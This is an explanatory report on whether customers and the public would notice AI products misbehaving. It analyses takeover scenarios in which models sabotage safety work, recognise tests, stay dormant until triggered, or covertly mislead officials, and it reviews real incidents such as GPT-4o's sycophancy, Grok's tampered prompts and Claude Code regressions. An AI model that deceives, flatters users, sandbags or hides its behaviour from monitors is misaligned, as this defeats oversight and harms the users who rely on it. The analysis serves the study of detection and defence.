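# Would customers and the public notice if AI products were turned against their users?

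## Why outside detection matters to the takeover argument

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems, or a small group of people who control them, gain irreversible power over the rest of society. An AI is misaligned when it acts against the intentions of its developer or its users. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop the most capable models, and each sells the same model to many customers, either as an assistant that answers questions or as an agent that carries out tasks such as writing code, moving files and sending email. Some accounts of takeover depend on this wide use. A misaligned model, or the people who run the company that made it, would not need to break into firms, ministries and homes, because the product is already in use there.

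Coordinated misbehaviour here means many copies of an AI product acting against their users toward a common end, whether or not the copies communicate. They may not need to communicate, because copies of a model share the same weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and so tend to react alike to the same situation. A common reply to this concern is that somebody would notice. Outside detection is discovery by anyone other than the developer, including customers, evaluators, security researchers, journalists and users.

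### The takeover argument

Holden Karnofsky uses numbers to make the takeover argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He assumes, without defending the assumption there, that AI systems with human-like skill at research and planning coordinate to overthrow humanity, and asks only whether they could win. Adapting figures from a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra, he supposes that training such a model takes about 10^30 computing operations and that running one copy takes about 10^14 per second. The hardware that trained the model could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky estimates that a population of roughly that size would equal 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

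Karnofsky expects companies to do most of the spreading, since the AI copies earn money. In his scenario, firms bring them into high-level decisions, and perhaps armies let them operate drones. The copies mostly behave, just as discontented people mostly avoid doomed revolts until they see a real chance. Somebody occasionally catches one stealing or lying, but the world keeps using AI. If the copies' plan became obvious to everyone, though, people could attack or switch off the few sites that hold most of the servers. The copies therefore recruit human allies to rent property for them, or pretend to do useful work on a company's own machines. Concealment matters in his account until the AIs hold a base that humans cannot easily shut down. He expects warning signs but doubts they would be enough, because people in civil wars go from not fighting to fighting rather quickly.

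*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a more detailed scenario about a fictional company, OpenBrain, and its successive models. Outsiders play a significant part, but only late in the story. Agent-4 works only inside the company. An older model, Agent-3, finds that Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when testers add random noise to it, which suggests it had been sabotaging the work. Probes of its internal activity also flag thoughts about deception and takeover. Worried researchers write a memo, and a whistleblower leaks it to the *New York Times* in October 2027. Congress sends subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. A joint committee of company and government then votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and a few quick fixes remove the warning signs without addressing their cause.

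Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. By December the most powerful members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders consult Agent-5 directly, most of them for hours a day, and it plays down whatever would go against it. A few critics say so, but hardly anyone listens because their evidence is circumstantial and earlier predictions of AI disaster have failed. The general public doesn't get Agent-5 until 2028.

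A company's leaders could in principle use the same channel by having a model trained to favour them in secret. Officials in *AI 2027* worry that OpenBrain's own aims may diverge from those of the United States. This kind of misuse is harder to detect in one respect, because the people who keep the logs and write the system card (the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards) may be the ones hiding it. Detection then depends more on outsiders than it does when the model alone is at fault. In that case the developer's staff have reason to help find the problem, and in the story they find it first.

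### The case for early exposure

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They see AI as a tool, like electricity, that will spread over decades and that people can keep under control. They argue that organisations trust a system with consequential decisions only after it has performed reliably on less important ones. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, and it would never reach a position of trust.

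This is a good answer to an AI that misunderstands its instructions, but a weaker one to an AI that behaves well as long as the stakes are low, which is the case Karnofsky assumes. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss this objection, usually called deceptive alignment, and grant that leading models have already shown some deception. They treat it as an engineering problem. In their view, developers test for it, better AI helps catch it, and defenders can examine the inside of a suspect system. But only someone with the model's weights can do that last check. Most customers of a closed model reach it through an API, the interface through which their software sends requests and receives answers, so they cannot look inside.

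Part of the reply to the takeover argument does not depend on detection. Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences to be downstream of the model, in financial controls, safety rules, circuit breakers and the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its task requires. An agent that cannot move money without a second signature is limited even if its owner doesn't suspect it. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a follow-up from the same institute, argues for this approach because it spreads defences across society, whereas restricting who may have AI relies on a single chokepoint.

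Reputation is supposed to help as well. The self-driving company Cruise lost its licence and fell behind its more careful rival Waymo, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the link between safety and success was causal. But they note that while harm from a road accident is fairly easy to trace to the product, harm from social media feeds is extremely hard to trace, and researchers still dispute the results. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Slanted advice from an assistant looks much more like the social media case, which weakens the reply in the cases that matter most for takeover. They also concede that misbehaviour by an agent in control of almost every consumer device might cause catastrophically widespread loss of data. Their answer is to prevent such concentration.

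Competition could also make detection easier, since a customer can ask two vendors' models the same question and compare the answers. Karnofsky objects that rival AIs might coordinate with one another against humans, in which case having more vendors wouldn't help. This happens in *AI 2027*, where a Chinese model, DeepCent-2, is the only party that understands what Agent-5 is doing and makes a bargain with it at humanity's expense. But a story isn't evidence that rival models would coordinate, and Karnofsky simply assumes it. If the assumption is wrong, comparing competing products is among the better ways for outsiders to detect a problem.

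### What each observer can see

Users see only their own conversations with a model, not the answers it gave other people. They usually can't see the system prompt either, which is the standing instructions that a developer or customer gives the model before the user's message. A user who gets a single odd reply can hardly tell whether the product has changed or the answer was just unlucky.

Firms are better placed to notice. They can log every request and answer, and where they run agents, they can also record which files the agents changed, which messages they sent and which commands they ran. Firms or their vendors can add guardrails, which are filters or rules that block certain inputs, outputs or actions. A firm can compare its logs across weeks and departments, but not with other customers' traffic. Someone also has to read them. In *AI 2027*, people take several days to double-check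 what the AI system Agent-3 does in one, and they can monitor only a small minority of its output. *AI 2027* adds that misalignment will be much easier to notice if future systems still reason in readable English.

Evaluators choose their own tests and sometimes obtain the weights. With a reference copy, a trusted version of a model, they can check whether a company is still serving the same version. But they can miss behaviour that appears only in ordinary work. Agent-4 in the scenario recognises its tests because they are shorter and simpler than its daily tasks, and adjusts its behaviour. Security researchers can examine what a product leaves behind, such as the code it writes or the connections it opens. Journalists depend on what others bring them, such as screenshots or leaked memos. This also limits public records such as the AI Incident Database, which, as Narayanan and Kapoor point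 out, draws on news reports and so reflects the selective process by which incidents become news.

### From exposure to response

For outside detection to stop anything, four things have to happen. First, an outsider must have the affected output or action in front of them or in their records (exposure). Second, someone must see that it is wrong (recognition). Third, someone must trace the fault to the AI product and to its cause, which may be accident, policy, tampering or the model's own aims (attribution). Finally, someone must respond in time.

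*AI as Normal Technology* gives a medical example in which exposure did not by itself lead to recognition or attribution. A tool from the health software company Epic predicted which patients would develop sepsis, and it seemed highly accurate when Epic validated it internally. In hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. The missed patients were in the hospitals' records all along, so exposure was complete, but recognizing the failure required comparing the tool's predictions with what later happened to the patients. Attributing it required examining the tool's inputs, one of which recorded whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The model had learned from a clue that would not exist when a hospital needed the prediction.

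A sepsis tool can at least be checked against a diagnosis, while advice about a merger or a treaty often can't be checked against anything comparable, or only years later. What people do next also depends on which cause they identify. A bug calls for a repair, a company policy for public pressure or another vendor, and tampering for a security investigation. Only the model's own aims would call for taking it out of service everywhere, and that cause is the hardest for an outsider to establish from transcripts.

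The chance of overall success is the product of the chances of success at each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. With four steps at 80 per cent each, it is about 41 per cent. In *AI 2027*, recognition succeeds, but attribution stays in dispute because the probes are known to raise false alarms (reports of misbehaviour where none occurred) and each anomaly could pass for one of the usual oddities of AI work. The response then fails by a narrow vote. In the scenario's alternative ending, OpenBrain establishes that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, questions whether this shutdown would work, because a system so capable might not submit to it.

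The detection lag is the time from the start of a behaviour to its recognition by an outsider, and any response has to fit into the time left after it. *AI 2027* gives December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of keeping control, two months after the newspaper story appeared in October.

### How many requests exposure takes

Exposure is the one step that simple arithmetic can describe. Suppose that a product misbehaves in a share p of requests, and that an observer holds n requests drawn at random. One request is unaffected with probability 1 − p, and all n are unaffected with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of holding at least one affected request is therefore

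1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose 0.03 per cent of requests are affected, a rate that comes up in the case of the hidden limits in Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. The chance of at least one affected request is then about 3 per cent in 100 requests and 26 per cent in 1,000. It reaches 95 per cent at roughly 10,000 requests, which contain three affected ones on average. For any small rate p, reaching 95 per cent takes about 3/p requests. Somebody who asks an assistant ten questions a day would need nearly three years to make 10,000 requests, while a firm that handles 10,000 customer enquiries daily would need one day.

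Someone who holds an affected request must still recognise that something is wrong with the answer. If a reader would recognise one affected answer in a hundred, the rate that counts is p multiplied by 0.01, and the number of requests that somebody has to read rises from 10,000 to about a million. If readers also wrongly object to one sound answer in a thousand, they will raise about ten false alarms among 10,000 requests, against at most three or so true ones, and each alarm takes time to investigate. Models also make ordinary mistakes, so a suspicious answer is weak evidence of anything worse.

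### Loud, thinly spread, targeted and dormant misbehaviour

The formula also assumes that misbehaviour affects everyone equally, which an adversary would have good reason to avoid. The form of the misbehaviour matters a lot too.

When misbehaviour is loud, meaning frequent and obvious to anyone who meets it, a large public finds it fast. Sydney, the early chatbot in Microsoft's Bing, behaved erratically in long conversations, which its developers had evidently not foreseen. Narayanan and Kapoor cite it as a failure that testing missed, though it seems extremely obvious in hindsight. The reply to the takeover argument is strongest for loud misbehaviour, but a competent schemer would be least likely to misbehave this way.

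Misbehaviour can instead be spread thinly, with each instance minor or rare, such as a slightly biased recommendation or a flaw in one piece of code out of thousands. Some customers will then almost certainly encounter it, but it will be hard to recognise because each instance alone looks like a mistake or a matter of opinion. Someone has to collect many instances and test whether the errors lean in one direction. Firms with large logs can do this in principle, but single users cannot.

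The formula also fails when a model targets particular people. If it misleads only a few dozen officials, p is zero for everyone else, and requests from the general public will reveal nothing, however many there are. Agent-5 in *AI 2027* gains influence this way. It cultivates powerful people and considers crude methods such as blackmail only when it is extremely sure it won't be caught. The targets could notice that they are being misled, but they are few, they may have reasons to keep quiet, and they have come to rely on the adviser they would have to suspect.

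Dormant misbehaviour appears only after a trigger, such as a particular word, date or context. Until then, the chance p that any given observer detects it is zero, so the chance that at least one of n observers does, 1 − (1 − p)^n, is also zero, however large n is. An honest model and a dormant one would both be expected to show a perfect record over a billion conversations, so the record does not distinguish them.

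The best argument that outsiders would notice is probably that real systems are unlikely to stay perfectly dormant. When hundreds of millions of copies share a disposition, they have an enormous number of chances to reveal it early. If each request carried a one-in-a-billion chance of a premature move, three billion requests would bring the chance of at least one to 95 per cent. Karnofsky allows for such slips, which he attributes to bugs, errors and other unusual conditions, but he does not expect them to make the world stop using AI. A single strange transcript looks like a glitch, so the difficulty lies less in seeing a slip than in identifying its cause, and it matters a great deal whether anyone collects such transcripts and compares them.

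A short, decisive attack leaves the least evidence beforehand. Slower schemes need preparation that leaves traces, such as rented servers, payments and recruited people, though in Karnofsky's account these are under the names of human owners. A product that already has the necessary access can skip most of that preparation. In the case that Narayanan and Kapoor concede, an agent on almost every device destroys its users' data, and the first abnormal log entry could be the attack itself. Detecting it within an hour would be excellent by most standards but might still be too late to help. Before the attack, an outsider could look only for the model's disposition to attack, by guessing at triggers in tests or by studying the weights, which customers of closed models cannot inspect. Those customers can, however, decide how much an agent is able to delete.

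## How users and reporters noticed changes in ChatGPT and Grok

In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's ChatGPT made it flatter its users. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, went wrong in February, May and July that year after changes to its instructions. When the start date of a change is known, outsiders noticed the problem within hours or a few days. They were much worse at finding the cause, and most of the problems they caught could be seen without checking any facts.

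### The GPT-4o update, day by day

In spring 2025, ChatGPT ran on a model called GPT-4o. The product had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began rolling out a new version of the model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, according to the company's second account of the episode, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users. It flattered them, but also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts.

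Users posted screenshots in which ChatGPT praised whatever they had typed, and one person reported on Reddit that it had backed a decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae (2026). Some people tested it deliberately. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites an exchange, first reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT wrote lines praising hunger.

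OpenAI's staff watched usage figures and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April they had concluded that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI therefore took at most three days to detect the problem, and the episode lasted about five.

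Outsiders deserve only part of the credit for noticing the problem, because OpenAI was also monitoring its own signals. Those signals included user feedback, however, and the company thanked the people who had spoken up. The press noticed soon afterwards. Willison (2025), a software developer's blog, reported on 30 April that several journalists had already been in touch about the problem.

In its first account, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, which made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". In its second, on 2 May, it explained the mechanism. During reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to prompts, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each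 change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

No user could have worked this out from the replies. People outside the company recognised the fault, but its attribution came from OpenAI alone.

### Why OpenAI's own checks passed it

OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before launch. Results from offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. But none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, so they did not help catch a model that was too nice to ordinary users.

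OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their ratings and usage with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. The only warning came from expert testers, who spend time talking with each new model. Some thought its behaviour felt slightly off, though they worried more about tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI weighed the good test results against these vague misgivings and launched the new version, a decision it later described as wrong.

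The users who exposed the fault had also, as a group, rewarded it, first through the thumbs-up data used in training and again in the A/B test. Users rate one reply at a time, and someone who has just read that his business plan is brilliant has little reason to complain. The praise is easier to doubt when he sees it beside twenty screenshots in which everybody's plan is brilliant. Users made such comparisons on social media, outside the product, and this probably did much to expose the fault.

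Users will give good ratings to slanted advice if they enjoy the slant, and a developer that trains on those ratings will strengthen it. GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 was crude enough for people to laugh at, and it arrived all at once. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. If the same shift had been spread over all five, users would have had no sudden change to notice.

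OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so users noticed it without being told by the company. Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch and to list known limitations when announcing updates, even small ones.

### Grok in February 2025

Unlike most assistants, Grok also answers questions in public posts on Musk's social network, X. This lets users easily compare its answers and helps explain how quickly reporters could confirm users' claims.

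The decisive evidence in February was the text of Grok's instructions. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) recounts that X users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on the platform and asked to see its reasoning. The output included an instruction to ignore all sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. VentureBeat traced screenshots of the output to a user named "Wyatt Walls". xAI left its system prompts open to users, according to Fortune (2025), so others could look too.

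Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the instruction on 23 February. He blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. He said the employee had seen negative posts on X and made the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help. eWeek adds that the code reviewers missed it. Babuschkin said that Musk was not involved and that xAI reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out. Czopek's chronology does not give the time of the change, so it is unclear how many hours it lasted.

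Grok's answers alone would hardly have exposed this change, because a list of prominent misinformers that omits two names looks like an opinion or the result of a poor search. People were convinced by a written sentence that somebody at xAI had plainly added.

A later, less obvious change left no such sentence. In tests in April, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that xAI may have been using other controls, such as further training or adjustments to the probabilities of particular outputs. When someone asked for openness about such controls, Babuschkin answered "Good point". The cause may have been innocent, such as a routine update or a change in Grok's search results. Outsiders who see only Grok's answers cannot tell which explanation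 is right.

### The "white genocide" replies of May 2025

On Wednesday 14 May, Grok began answering unrelated questions by discussing an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa, for which there is no evidence. One user asked about a baseball player's pay and another posted a picture of a dog, and Grok replied to both about South African farm murders. When users objected, Grok apologised and immediately returned to the subject. In several replies it wrote that it had been instructed to treat the genocide as real.

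xAI later put the start at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, in a statement that 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reproduces. Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at the *New York Times*, first documented the pattern the same day, and Gizmodo and CNBC confirmed it independently. 404 Media puts the length of the episode at a few hours and Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* at several. Both the detection lag and the duration thus fit within a day.

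xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company acknowledged that somebody had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. It named nobody. Nor did it disclose what had happened to the people responsible, which Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* pointed out. It promised to publish its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, to add checks on employees and to set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock.

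If xAI's explanation is true, the Grok incident is the closest public parallel to insider tampering with an AI product. One person, or a few, would have got past a review and given every public copy of the chatbot a political slant overnight. The public noticed because the slant appeared even in answers to questions about baseball. If the instruction had taken effect only when people asked about South Africa, its answers on that disputed subject would have been debatable, and it might have lasted much longer. A more patient insider could also have altered the training data, which would have left no written instruction for users to extract.

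xAI's explanation might also be false. Musk had repeatedly promoted the claim that Grok was repeating, and this was the second time in three months that xAI had attributed such a change to an employee acting without permission. The Decoder doubted that these were coincidences. Observers could establish that the replies were wrong and that an instruction had caused them, but they had only xAI's word that the instruction came from a rogue employee and was not company policy.

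X appears to have deleted many of the replies afterwards, so the remaining public record is largely screenshots and press reports. A related but less conspicuous problem lasted longer than the replies. On 15 May Grok questioned whether the Nazis had murdered six million Jews and suggested that someone might have manipulated the number for political reasons. The Decoder suggested this may have been a side effect of the same tampering, since the altered prompt reportedly also called for scepticism towards mainstream narratives. By 21 May Grok was using mainstream academic sources to answer questions on both subjects.

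### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

xAI gave the most exact timing for the third incident. In a statement that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, it dated the faulty update to about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and said that the update was live for 16 hours. On 8 July Grok praised Adolf Hitler, linked Jewish surnames to extremism and referred to itself as "MechaHitler". Sixteen hours from 11 p.m. leads to 3 p.m. Pacific, or 6 p.m. on the US east coast, and Czopek reports that around 6 p.m. Eastern the Grok account disowned its earlier posts.

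xAI said that it observed the replies on the morning of 8 July. On that account the lag was no more than 13 hours, and at least three more passed before the company took the bot offline. The Grok account gave the public some of the credit that evening, in a post thanking "the millions of users on X" for helping xAI to identify the problem quickly, which Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes.

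This time xAI blamed no employee. Musk said on 9 July that Grok had been too compliant and too easy for users to manipulate. Two days later the company blamed old code that had brought discarded instructions back into use. Its engineers had removed parts of the instructions to see whether the behaviour went away, and they identified three passages as the cause. These were a description of Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct, an instruction to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and an instruction to write engaging, human-sounding replies. With these in place, Grok tended to echo whatever hatred was already in a thread.

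A rival explanation is that xAI had added a line to its published instructions over the weekend of 4 July, saying that Grok should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The Verge reported this on 7 July, a day before the posts that caused the scandal, and experts told Czopek that the instructions had probably played a role. The timing fits xAI's explanation better, because the worst posts fall inside the 16-hour window and the line had been published several days earlier. The two causes may have worked together, and only xAI could separate their effects by removing each change in turn and testing Grok again.

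xAI began publishing Grok's prompts in May, which gave reporters an early warning. But if xAI's July account is right, Grok was also running on instructions that were not in the current published prompt, so reporters could not have found them on GitHub.

### Model switching and the study of 54,861 posts

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Users had previously picked a model themselves, but the new ChatGPT chose a version for each question. After three days of protest, OpenAI brought back GPT-4o as an option, according to El Correo's *Errores de bulto, demasiada formalidad… por qué ChatGPT-5 acumula tantas críticas* (2025). In September, users noticed that ChatGPT was switching between models without telling them. Such a switch is easier to notice than a slow change in a single model, because the old and new voices can appear in the same conversation.

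The most systematic evidence on how users react to changes in AI products comes from a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues. According to Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026), they treated two updates as natural experiments. One was the companion app Replika's abrupt removal of erotic role-play in February 2023, after Italy's data protection authority had raised concerns about minors. The other was the arrival of GPT-5. The researchers collected 54,861 posts from the two products' Reddit forums from the 30 days before and after each change. A language model classified the mood and emotion of every post and marked references to a lost or altered AI. Two of the researchers checked 350 posts by hand, according to Infobae's *Por qué las actualizaciones de chatbots emocionales pueden tener impacto* (2026), and the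 team also ran seven surveys with 1,452 participants.

The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 per cent for Replika and from 20 to 33 per cent for ChatGPT. On the Replika forum, the share stayed high for 29 of the next 30 days. Users there mostly grieved, while ChatGPT users were more often angry. Many users said the chatbot was gone or had become someone else.

Replika had not announced its change, so that half of the study is evidence of whether users notice changes. Users recognised the change from the chatbot's tone. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?*, certain words now set off scripted replies that sounded corporate and sometimes legal. OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 beforehand, so the rise in negative posts about ChatGPT measures displeasure at a change people already knew about. De Freitas acknowledges that Reddit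 users are also a self-selected group and probably heavier users than most. Both updates changed how the product talked, and the study does not compare them with an update that changed only how often it was right.

Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University studied a narrower group, the people who campaigned on X to keep GPT-4o. She analysed 1,482 posts from 381 accounts over nine days, and The Decoder summarises her findings in *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*. About 27 per cent of the posts expressed attachment to the model, and about 13 per cent came from people who depended on it for their work. This second group complained that GPT-5 was less creative, less nuanced and colder, though they might have been expected to care most about correct answers.

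### The accuracy drop of October 2026

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna to make its answers shorter and less ingratiating. The model serves ChatGPT's free users, subscribers to the cheap Go plan and people who are not logged in. In an addendum to the system card, OpenAI reported that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of its measures, though fewer than the model it had offered in August. Infobae notes that the error rates appear only in a chart.

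According to the addendum, the main score on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and the score on the harder questions fell from 27.2 to 22.8. The score on a separate test of mental health conversations fell from 51.7 to 48.7. The average HealthBench answer became about 12 per cent shorter.

Infobae's report on the errors cites no user complaints. It relies on OpenAI's documents and on comments from a specialist website. This is weak evidence either way about whether any user noticed the errors, since complaints may exist that no reporter picked up. It is still possible to work out how hard it would have been for one person to notice them.

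Suppose, for illustration, that the main HealthBench scores were shares of correct answers, p₁ = 0.504 before the update and p₂ = 0.482 after it. A common standard for a test is that it should raise a false alarm 5 per cent of the time and catch a real change 80 per cent of the time. The number of answers that someone would have to mark from each version is then about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

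which comes to roughly 8,100. A person who asked ten questions a day would have collected about 220 answers from the earlier version in the 22 days before OpenAI replaced it. He would also need to know the right answer to every question, and people mostly ask because they don't.

More than 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week by then, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users*. Many of them must have received a wrong answer that the earlier version would have got right, but each would have looked like an ordinary mistake. Unlike in April 2025, when users noticed what OpenAI's tests had missed, this time the tests detected a change that individual users were poorly placed to see. The public learned of it because OpenAI chose to publish the result.

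These cases suggest, but do not prove, that users notice changes in tone more readily than changes in accuracy. The changes in tone were large and sudden, while accuracy fell by only a few points, so the size of the change may matter as much as its kind. A fairer test would change tone for one group of users and accuracy for another by a comparable amount, then count the complaints from each. There is still good reason to expect a difference, because anyone can judge a reply's tone by reading it, but judging its accuracy takes outside knowledge.

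### Complaints that may be false alarms

After GPT-5 launched, users complained that it invented facts more often and had a colder manner, according to El Correo. These complaints do not establish that the error rate had gone up. People who already dislike a new model may look harder for its mistakes, and users can easily blame an update for the first wrong answer they see after it.

It is hard to estimate from the famous cases how often such complaints are false alarms, because those cases became famous after a company confirmed them. OpenAI admitted the flattery, and xAI admitted all three changes to Grok. Companies rarely issue statements about complaints that lead nowhere, so few are recorded as false alarms. The forum study gives some idea of how common negative posts were even before a major change: they made up one in five posts on the ChatGPT forum in the month before GPT-5's release.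 Not all of them alleged that the product had changed, but a real warning about a subtle fault would have had to stand out among them.

A company's denial does not prove a complaint wrong either. In April 2025, OpenAI's offline tests and user ratings both looked good, but the people who felt that something was off were right. To show that a complaint is a false alarm, someone has to run the old and new versions on the same questions, and ordinary ChatGPT users cannot do that once the old version is gone. Business customers may have better evidence in their logs, which customers went back to during the complaints about the programming tool Claude Code. The sabotage accusations of November 2026 needed the same kind of checking.

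## How customers' logs exposed faults in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reads and edits files and runs commands on the programmer's own computer, while the Claude model that chooses each step runs on Anthropic's servers. Customers therefore have a detailed record of what the product did. In March and April 2026, many of them complained that Claude Code had got worse. Fortune (2026) reported that some had cancelled their subscriptions and that users felt "gaslit" by the company's response. They were right that something was wrong, but Anthropic didn't explain it until about seven weeks after the first fault, and its explanation doesn't account for most of the decline described in the best-documented complaint.

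### The three changes Anthropic found

In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the harness, the software between the user and the model. The model's weights had not changed, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes, and customers who called the model directly through the API did not have the problem.

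One change reduced how much Claude reasons by default. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers or acts, and a setting called reasoning effort controls how much it writes. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because some users were waiting so long that the screen appeared frozen. In the company's own tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results much faster. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic had explained the change in a dialog box, and it now added notices reminding users they could switch back, but most stayed on medium. It restored a high default on 7 April, after 34 days.

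On 26 March Anthropic tried to make it cheaper to resume an old session. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation so that it can see why it made each edit. Anthropic's servers also keep a processed copy of the conversation, called a cache, which is gone by the time a session has been idle for more than an hour. Anthropic intended to delete the old reasoning from such sessions once, then keep later reasoning as usual, but a bug repeated the deletion on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less memory of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The deletions also meant later requests couldn't use the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users used up their allowances too fast. It fixed the bug on 10 April.

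The last change came on 16 April, alongside a new and wordier model, Opus 4.7. Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between actions and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. While investigating the complaints, engineers ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. On one test, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3 per cent lower with the line in place, and Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April. A single customer would have needed thousands of graded tasks to detect a drop of that size.

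The caching bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and the staff's own use of the product. This was partly because many employees ran a different version from the one customers had, so customers were more exposed to the bug than Anthropic was. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause, and two unrelated experiments masked the bug when they tried to reproduce it. Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version.

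The three changes were also hard to tell apart. The lower effort setting and the caching bug overlapped for 12 days, and between 10 and 16 April none of the three was active. One fault appeared only in sessions that had been left idle, so some users never saw it. Anthropic began looking into reports in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in user feedback.

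### What the session logs contained

On 2 April Stella Laurenzo filed a public complaint on the GitHub page where Anthropic collects reports of problems with Claude Code, according to vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* identifies her as a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. She and a collaborator, Ben Vanik, had been running more than 50 Claude Code sessions at once to work on compilers and graphics drivers.

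Her complaint was based on an analysis of 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April. The files contained 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls, which are single actions such as reading a file or running a command. Vanik published a copy as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). He had built the tools for the analysis, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the text from his logs. The data therefore seem to come largely from one very heavy user and cover four projects.

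The main finding was that Claude had moved from researching first to editing first. In Vanik's copy, the measure of this is the number of file reads divided by the number of file edits. A broader ratio adds searches to the reads and counts every kind of change to a file.

| Measure | 30 Jan–12 Feb | 13 Feb–7 Mar | 8–23 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Research actions per change | 8.7 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
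| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These measures are good because they record what the agent did rather than how anyone felt about it. An agent that edits files it hasn't read will break things, and the user interrupted more often as the agent read less. Screenshots could not have provided these figures.

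The comparison has weaknesses, though. Judging by the percentages, the good period had only about 1,160 edits, against some 14,900 in the bad one. The reading ratio also fell within the good period, from 21.8 in a partial first week to 6.3 and then 5.2. Vanik's work changed too. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one project, and in early March he went up to ten or more across ten projects. New projects and unsupervised agents could alter the ratio even if the model stayed the same.

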